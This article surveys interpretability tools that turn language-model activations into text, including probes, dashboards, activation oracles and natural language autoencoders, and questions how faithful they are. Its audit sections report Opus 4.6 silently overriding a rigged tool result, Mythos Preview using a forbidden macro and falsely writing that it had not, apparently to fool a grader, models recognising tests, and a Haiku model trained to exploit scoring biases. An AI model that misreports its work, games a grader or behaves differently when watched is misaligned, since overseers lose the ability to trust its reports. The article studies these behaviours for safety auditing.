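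It's less clear where the 94% comes from. The model may treat users as men until it has evidence otherwise, as ChatGPT apparently did with Viégas. But the probe was trained on conversations full of clues about gender, so its reading of a message without any may be a poor guide to how the model would treat the sender. Comparing the model's answers to neutral messages with its answers to men and women would help decide between these explanations. A male default in Llama 2 Chat could also have contributed to TalkTuner's lower accuracy for women, since the reading would be correct for men from the start but for women only after some evidence.

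### When users correct the picture

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that models largely retain a demographic attribute that the user states outright, but for a number of groups, stereotypical content elsewhere in the conversation still significantly shifts the model's internal representation of the user. Using a probe to steer the representation back towards the stated group helps to counter this shift.

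Some users would rather the chatbot made no assumptions about them. The researchers tried to achieve this by steering towards a "no information" category when the user had stated nothing, but the results were less encouraging. Answers to direct questions barely changed with either the stereotypes or the steering. A "don't guess my gender" control is therefore harder to build than one that replaces one guess with another, and using it may not visibly change some answers.

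Viégas and Wattenberg showed TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop where, according to Weaver, participants objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. The participants also worried that a simple interface can obscure a complex system. They proposed, among other things, studying real conversations as well as synthetic ones, which would also address Garg's criticism.

### Later dashboards

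Few tools since TalkTuner have shown activations to the general public. The 2026 survey *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* lists only three interfaces for lay users among its examples: TalkTuner and two versions of a tool called Neural Transparency.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, apply the idea to the chatbot's own personality. Users write instructions for a custom chatbot, and the tool predicts from the activations how empathetic, formal, sycophantic or toxic it will be. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be compassionate or detached, and subtracted its average activations in the detached answers from those in the compassionate ones. The score for a new set of instructions is

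s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where a is the list of activations at the end of the instructions, b is the direction for the trait, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. After rescaling, users see the scores as a circular chart with longer segments for stronger traits.

Some scores are more reliable than others. When another model wrote instructions that called for a trait at five levels, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart doesn't show users this difference, although they have good reason to check the hallucination score.

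In an experiment, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support, and about half saw the chart. Before seeing any scores, the participants guessed how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait. Their guesses were higher than the scores for empathy and honesty and lower for sycophancy, and they differed significantly from the scores for eleven of the fifteen traits that could be analysed. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users need such a tool. But they didn't compare the guesses with how the chatbots later behaved, so some of the differences may come from errors in the scores. They acknowledge that their rating scale may also have made the guesses look more extreme.

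People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But compared with people who did not see it, they did not revise their instructions more often, end up with different chatbot personalities or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They did report more trust in their chatbot, 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7. This effect is doubtful, because the group that saw the chart was slightly, though not significantly, more trusting beforehand, and trust did not grow more in one group than in the other.

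One participant's experience shows how such a chart could still help. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritising these, and the chatbot then gave them false information. The ten-minute conversations left little time for such discoveries. A chart based only on the initial instructions also cannot show changes in the chatbot's personality during the conversation. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) presents a version that updates throughout the conversation and reports that it gives users a more accurate sense of how the chatbot's behaviour drifts.

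## Can activations be translated into sentences?

A dashboard can show only what its designers thought to include. TalkTuner has a bar for the user's age but none for whether the chatbot took a question as a joke, and adding one would mean collecting labelled conversations and training another probe. A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. It has no fixed list of properties, so it could mention something that nobody thought to look for. SAEVerbalizer does something similar for features, but a feature's label stays the same for every input, whereas a verbalizer of activations describes what a model represents at one point in one text.

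### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. Researchers can replace one of these lists with an activation from elsewhere, which the model then processes as though it were a word. For example, when Claude answered the question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it had an internal pattern for Texas partway through its calculation. A researcher could copy the activation from that point into a second prompt, "X is best described as", in place of the X. The model might continue with "a state in the southern United States", although neither prompt contains the word "Texas".

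Two methods from 2024 work this way. Patchscopes, by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, is a general framework in which the researcher chooses where to copy the activation from, where to insert it and how to word the second prompt. SelfIE, by Haozhe Chen and colleagues, treats the activation as a message and has the model summarise it. Neither needs training, so researchers can try both on any model whose activations they can access.

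The drawback is that the model never learned to read such input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained copy of a model wrote nonsense when given one of the model's own later-layer activations in place of a word. They conclude from earlier research that untrained models can describe activations to some extent, but that training helps substantially.

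### Training on questions with known answers

Training a reader, a model that describes activations in words, requires activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can write a correct description of an arbitrary activation. Pan and colleagues got around this in LatentQA (2024) by instructing a chatbot to behave in a particular way and basing the description on that instruction. In one of their training examples, a user tells the chatbot to make its next response a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The chatbot agrees, and the user then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. Because the researchers know from the instruction what the chatbot is about to do, they can pair its activations with a question about how the assistant engages the user and the answer that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Choi and colleagues trained a similar reader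 to predict whether Llama would treat a user as a man or a woman.

Karvonen and colleagues call such models *activation oracles*. They found that an oracle gives better answers if it is first trained to reconstruct the text that an activation came from, a task that needs no planted answers. In one version, called PastLens, the model receives an activation and must reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens just before it.

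The correct answers for training can also come from experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models on answers from existing interpretability methods. The models learned to describe what a feature encodes, how swapping an internal activation affects the output, and which parts of the input influenced the answer. After tens of thousands of examples, they had some success with new questions of the same kinds. This comes closer to explaining a decision than describing one activation does, because some of the training answers are results of interventions.

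Researchers train all these models on examples whose answers they already know. When a chatbot gives a puzzling reply, nobody knows the answer, and the oracle must generalise from training examples that may be quite different from the new case. The question can also suggest a plausible answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the chatbot assumed the user was Russian, the oracle could answer "yes" without using the activation. For the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

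### Two models and a round trip

A natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations without labelled answers. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the text omits something important, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate, so researchers can score a description without knowing what the right one would be. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

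Both models start as copies of the target, the model whose activations they help explain. The verbalizer is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector (a list of numbers) and contains a placeholder, which the researchers replace with the activation. It responds with four or five snippets of text, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, often about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation.

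Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers first scale all activations to length 1. Since a loss is hard to interpret by itself, they report the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The term h̄ is the average activation over the whole collection of texts. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

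Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (1, 0) for texts about cooking and (0, 1) for texts about law. If both kinds of text were equally common, the average activation would be (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from both.

| | Cooking, rebuilt | Law, rebuilt | Loss | Fraction of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague descriptions | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
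| Better descriptions | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 | 0.84 |

### From summaries to trial and error

To give the two models a starting point, the researchers cut off passages of text at random places, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage. They asked Claude to imagine a language model reading the passage and list the four or five features that would matter most for predicting what came next. One passage, about the arrest of officials in Korea in 1519, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's summary noted that the name of the dynasty had to be completed before anything else could follow.

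The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. But Claude was given only the text, not the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer is imitating Claude's guesses about what another model might be representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

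The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Each description's reward is the negative of its squared reconstruction error, so descriptions with smaller errors get higher rewards. For the open models, the training algorithm compares the descriptions. If three descriptions of the cooking activation gave errors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the verbalizer would become more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the third. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, with the original activation as its target.

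Training raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount, so the gains slowed over time. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers tested them in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

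### Why the text need not be readable or true

The loss does not depend on what the text means to a human reader. In the two-number example, the verbalizer could write "law" for every cooking activation and "cooking" for every law activation, and the loss would still be 0.08 as long as the reconstructor learned the same swapped code. Meaningless syllables would work just as well. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

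Because training starts from Claude's summaries, words begin with their ordinary meanings, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code anyway. They shuffled the snippets in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French, and gave the altered text to the reconstructor. If the models had been using a code that depended on the exact wording, these changes would have made reconstruction much worse. It became only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen over training, so the information seems to be mostly in what the words mean. The researchers still think that enough further training would probably produce a private code.

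A readable description can also be false without doing much harm to the reconstruction. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty and the description names a king whom the text never mentions, the reconstructor can still infer the right dynasty. A false detail may even help if it suggests the right topic. The verbalizer makes false claims about the text at a substantial rate, so the researchers used other methods to check what they learned from its descriptions.

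### A rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse"

In one of these checks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet by rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, as earlier research had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

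To test this, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and the reconstructor turned both versions into activations. Subtracting the activation for the original text from the one for the edited text gave a direction, Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may lose part of it.

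The experiment shows that something in the description influenced the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made the model more likely to write that word anywhere.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while a formula in the hidden instructions gave a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction, even though the edit did not contain the answer. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

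### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even at tokens before the word "vodka", which suggests that the word didn't trigger the switch and that the model was already treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English.

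The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", confirming that the word was not necessary. They then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it and hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

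The researchers suspected the training data because the model's inference was so persistent and rested on so little evidence. If someone had translated a Russian user's message into English but left the reply in Russian, the model would have learned to pick up on signs of a user's native language. They searched for such examples and found them. The result is impressive because the descriptions revealed the inference about the user's native language without anyone having to suspect it first. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would directly test whether they caused the switching.

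An end user would have needed only a sentence such as "The model assumed you were a native Russian speaker." That explains the reply well enough, and the user would know at once whether the assumption was correct. Tracing the assumption to the training data is useful only to the developer.

### The tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Anyone who saw only the reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

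According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that number when it wrote the reply. The descriptions also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

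They checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much the features of a sparse autoencoder contribute to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's result. The graph therefore supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but not the claim about deception, which is based on where certain words appeared in the descriptions.

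### Auditors and researchers

Most people who use these tools today study models professionally. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used them in its safety audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training task, Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the line was meant to mislead the task's grader, but no such intent appeared in the model's written reasoning.

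Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better in tests than in real use. The descriptions of the model's activations showed signs of this recognition for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It was below 1% in real conversations.

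These percentages are useful only for comparisons. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test, so sampling more tokens could have raised every percentage. The percentages changed as they should when the researchers intervened. Steering the model towards its internal representation of being tested raised them, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower them.

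Anthropic also tested the tool on a problem with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, which led to strange behaviors such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the shared reason for these behaviors without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with only other tools.

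That is a clear improvement, but at least 85% of the attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the motive behind them. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the biases. This makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation.

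Anthropic has released its code and several trained autoencoders for open models, so researchers outside the company can use the method on those models. Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration. It announced autoencoders from outside contributors in June 2026 and added one with 1.5 billion parameters in July.

By the end of the year, Anthropic's production monitors, as well as its audits, relied on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team writes that he does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also explains that the team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos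 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, because an investigator can check each warning against other evidence. End users have no investigator to check the explanations they receive, so those explanations have to be more accurate.

### What would have to change for end users

The descriptions are hard to read. One snippet for the rabbit couplet begins "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern", and others describe what the final token sets up. The verbalizer that produces them learned its style from summaries about predicting the next word, and its writing got steadily worse during training. Removing a logarithm from the reward formula may help. In informal experiments, this gave much better writing for the same fraction of variance explained, though training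 was slower.

Another language model could rewrite the descriptions for ordinary readers, but the short, consistent paragraph that a user would prefer is a less complete account of the activation than the original. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had descriptions rewritten to be coherent, or condensed into two or three sentences, the reconstructor did substantially worse. The rewriting had removed contradictory claims and details, some of which evidently carried information about the activation.

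The amount of text is also a problem. The verbalizer writes up to 500 tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a 300-token reply could produce 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to process more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. So someone must choose a few activations to describe, and that choice can determine the explanation. In the arithmetic example, only the descriptions of activations at the answer mentioned deception.

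Users also tend to have a specific question, such as why a chatbot refused a request. An activation oracle can answer that question directly, but it may guess from the question's wording. An autoencoder instead describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may have nothing to do with the refusal. The researchers tried to combine the two approaches by training verbalizers to answer questions. This preparation improved the results, but the simpler PastLens training often worked just as well and required fewer resources.

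The provider of a commercial chatbot would have to run all of this. It might not need a new autoencoder for every update, because Claude's seem to keep working after further fine-tuning, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Checking the descriptions may be more expensive. For the rhyme, the Russian replies and the tool result, the researchers trusted a description only after they had changed the model's activations, altered the prompt, searched the training data or traced the computation. To give a user the same grounds for trust, the provider would have to run such a check on the user's own conversation and show the result beside the explanation.

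## Do the translated sentences describe the model?

A verbalizer can produce a convincing description that reveals nothing about the target model, although Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders to the public under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". An activation contains a good deal of information about the text the model has just read, and the verbalizer is a language model with plenty of general knowledge. It could recover roughly what the text is about and then write what any such model would write about it, and the description would still fit the conversation.

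Suppose the target has read a sentence about the United States, and someone asks the verbalizer which currency the activation relates to. It answers "the dollar". Nobody can tell from this answer whether the target's activation already represented the dollar, or represented only the United States and the verbalizer supplied the currency. A better test would ask for *privileged information*, which someone can get from a model's internals but not from its input or by questioning the model.

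### Answers without activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the standard tests of verbalizers can be passed without activations. These tests use simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. The target reads a text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer answers a question from the target's activations. Li and colleagues put the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model, which saw the text but not the activations.

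| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (untrained) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither verbalizer beat the text-only copy on average. Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it, because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer.

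These results show that the questions can't distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's answer from one that reads the topic and generates its own answer. They don't prove that the trained verbalizer ignored what the target had computed.

The second route is possible. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstructions were made from all the activations in one layer, the copy's answers were again about 64% correct on average. Reconstructions made from a single activation were much poorer, and the copy's best average accuracy was about 30%.

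Natural language autoencoders also work from a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the descriptions could not reproduce the whole input, because the training activations come from texts longer than a description can be. However, some descriptions quote sentences from the input word for word, and a verbalizer can often guess well from just the topic and the last few words. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tests they used to track training progress. Higher scores on those tests therefore do not show that the descriptions contain information beyond what the text provides.

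### People known only to the target

Li and colleagues needed facts that the target had learned and the verbalizer had not, so they invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They trained the target on made-up biographies and interviews, gave it prompts about these people, and asked the verbalizer about them.

In the first version of the dataset, the facts suited the names, so the trained verbalizer could guess a person's country from their name, as a reader might guess that Maria Silva comes from Brazil or Portugal. It named the right country 72% of the time, although it had never encountered these people. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer gave useful clues, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%. In the third version, both the names and the facts were invented. The trained verbalizer and Patchscopes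 both scored 0.00 on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

When the target had learned shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones. This is worrying for anyone who wants to know what a chatbot has assumed about them, because a stereotype in the description may come from the verbalizer rather than the chatbot.

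The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on the invented facts and leaving the target untrained. A faithful verbalizer should have scored about zero, since the target had not learned the facts. The trained verbalizer instead scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this, as the verbalizer had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute. But the target had not been trained on those answers, so even the correct guesses came from the verbalizer.

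The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may contain only weak information about the facts associated with a person's name. On a larger version of the dataset, again with at most ten answers per attribute, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Broader training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on their own shuffled dataset of 100 invented people. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. This test was easier than the one with wholly invented facts, because the answers were real foods and sports that the oracle could already name. In another test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying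 it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

So verbalizers can convey some privileged information, but at these rates a single answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and, because they never learned to express uncertainty, answer even when they have little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovery of the input text as the main difficulty in evaluating these oracles.

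### How often the claims are true of the text

Researchers can compare a description with the text the model read, but they have no ground truth for what the model was representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the text. About 64% of the claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. For the rabbit couplet, descriptions quoted an introductory line that was not in the prompt.

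These specific, fluent but false claims are confabulations. They are even more common in the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the claims against the text. They also had it answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

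| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Questions answered correctly from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 83% |

A description can be informative but mostly wrong. In one example, the text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was stating someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell. A reader could correctly answer a question about the kind of passage but would get the name wrong.

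The percentages in the middle column don't measure how often claims about the model are false. For example, a claim that the model expects a list to follow might be true of the model even if nothing in the text supports it. But a user can't distinguish such claims from the invented names around them.

### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that rebuilding an activation from a sentence tests only whether the sentence identifies the activation, which it can do even if it describes the activation wrongly. Similarly, a party guest told to look for "the man drinking champagne" may find the right man even if his glass contains sparkling water.

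An experiment from August 2026 showed how far the two can diverge. Researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's summaries of texts, as is usual. The other started from statements about texts that Claude had been told to make false. Given an announcement of a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained both autoencoders with the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged their claims, giving partial credit for those that were partly right.

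| | Ordinary summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Fraction of variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly more accurate but cut the share of true claims from the ordinary autoencoder by almost two-thirds.

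The false descriptions stayed loosely on topic and usually got the last word of the text right, which helps to explain the result. A third autoencoder, trained using only the part of each summary that dealt with the last token, reached 0.67. A small amount of correct information may therefore account for most of the score.

Training removed text that was useless for reconstruction. In one variant, Claude's summaries all ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

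In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested the released Qwen autoencoder by replacing one specific claim in a description at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the rebuilt activation got worse. The change made a clear difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses many cases, since a similar check detected only 28% of topics known to be in the activation. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%.

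Paraphrasing a description did little harm to reconstruction, but masking its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject matter. A probe also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details in the descriptions are probably not in the activations. The verbalizer learned to write from Claude's detailed summaries, and it may produce names and quotations even when the activation contains none.

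Qwen2.5-7B is a small, dated model, and the results for Opus 4.6 are much better, even though the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61 compared with 0.70). A provider that advertised the higher figure would therefore be advertising the less truthful tool. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that rebuilding activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

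### The developers' replies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users of the tool to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur. They compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the text's content were more likely to be true when they appeared at several positions. The advice is therefore useful for learning what a text is about, but they did not test whether recurring claims about the model's reasoning are also more likely to be true.

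A case in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a repeated theme in the descriptions may be accurate and still lead to the wrong explanation. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma-3-27B looked up "xqc", the channel of a famous streamer. The descriptions at those tokens frequently mentioned famous streamers. A language model that read them concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and that changing the settings of an unrelated tool would make no difference. In fact Gemma had copied "xqc" from that tool's default setting, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers changed the setting.

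The developers also found that deleting true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. In principle, the reconstructor could therefore be used to detect false claims. But they describe the effect as noisy and the reconstructor as only a weak check on any single claim, which fits Dingeto's result. If false claims made reconstruction worse, further training should also have reduced them. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

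Lek and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Their alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations it could refer to, instead of for predicting a single one. This reward kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation, so the problem may be partly fixable.

The developers' most impressive evidence is the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the tool helped an AI auditor find a planted motive. The researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in scoring systems. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included those documents. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even though its training data did not include them.

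The information was therefore somewhere in the altered model. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, and Li and colleagues showed that a verbalizer can report facts that only it has learned. Running the same verbalizer on activations from the original Haiku would help show where the information came from. If the Oxford study still appeared, it must have come from the verbalizer's own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since either source exposes what the training put into the model, but it should matter a great deal to a user who wants to know what produced a particular answer.

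A planted motive may also be unusually easy to spot, because any mention of it in the descriptions looks unrelated to the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues, who include three of the autoencoder's developers, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The cause was an ordinary feature of the prompt, so a mention of it in a description would not have stood out.

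The researchers collected 1,294 such predictions about Gemma and asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each edit would change the behaviour. Its score was how often it rated an edit that changed the behaviour as more likely to do so than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 with only the transcript and 0.808 when it also had the autoencoder's descriptions. Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not help either. In a sample of 479 edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated the cause for only three. They usually mentioned the feature and the behaviour separately, without connecting them.

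The same researchers looked again at the published successes, including the replies in Russian. They described each behaviour to older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five hypotheses. In at least 60% of attempts, the first three hypotheses included the cause that the autoencoder had revealed. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data behind the Russian replies as its first guess nine times out of ten. A capable model could therefore have suggested the same explanations without seeing any activations, though this doesn't make the descriptions wrong.

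### When the question changes the answer

An activation oracle's answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a check that an oracle should pass easily. The target model had already written its recommendation, to walk, and the activations included the tokens where it did so. The researchers kept the activations the same and changed only the question.

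| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

Someone who asked only the first question might have concluded that the target had not yet reached an answer. A "no" from an oracle therefore means little unless the same wording has produced a "yes" when "yes" is known to be correct. The best result is not very reassuring either, because random guessing between the last question's two options would get 11 or more right about one time in ten.

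It would help to know when an oracle's answer is a guess, but current oracles don't provide a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Galke Poech, 2026) studies ways to obtain one. The four oracles in that study were correct on 17% to 65% of the samples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider an oracle's confabulations harder to recognise than an autoencoder's, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

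### What a user could take from one sentence

Suppose a chatbot answers an English message in Russian, and the provider displays a verbalizer's explanation: "The model replied in Russian because it took the user for a native speaker named Dmitri."

The theme is the most trustworthy part. The activation probably contained something related to Russian, although even for Opus 4.6 about a third of the claims about themes were not true of the text. The name is not trustworthy unless the user can find it in the conversation.

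The claim that the model took the user for a native speaker is harder to assess, because no one has measured how often such claims are true. If the message mentions vodka, the verbalizer could have made the connection to Russia on its own. The original case was more convincing because the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. A user who sees only one sentence cannot check that.

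The user cannot rely on the word "because." To test whether the assumption mattered, they could resend the message with a note that they speak only English. If the chatbot then answers in English, the note changed the reply, but that would not prove that the original reply depended on an assumption about the user's native language.

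## How can an explanation be tested against the computation?

The user who got a reply in Russian could test the explanation only by resending the message. Researchers with access to the activations can test an explanation's causal claim by changing something inside the network and checking whether the explanation predicts the result. Their tests range from comparing predictions, which leaves the network unchanged, to mathematical proof, which covers every input of a given kind but works only on small networks.

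### Agreement on new inputs

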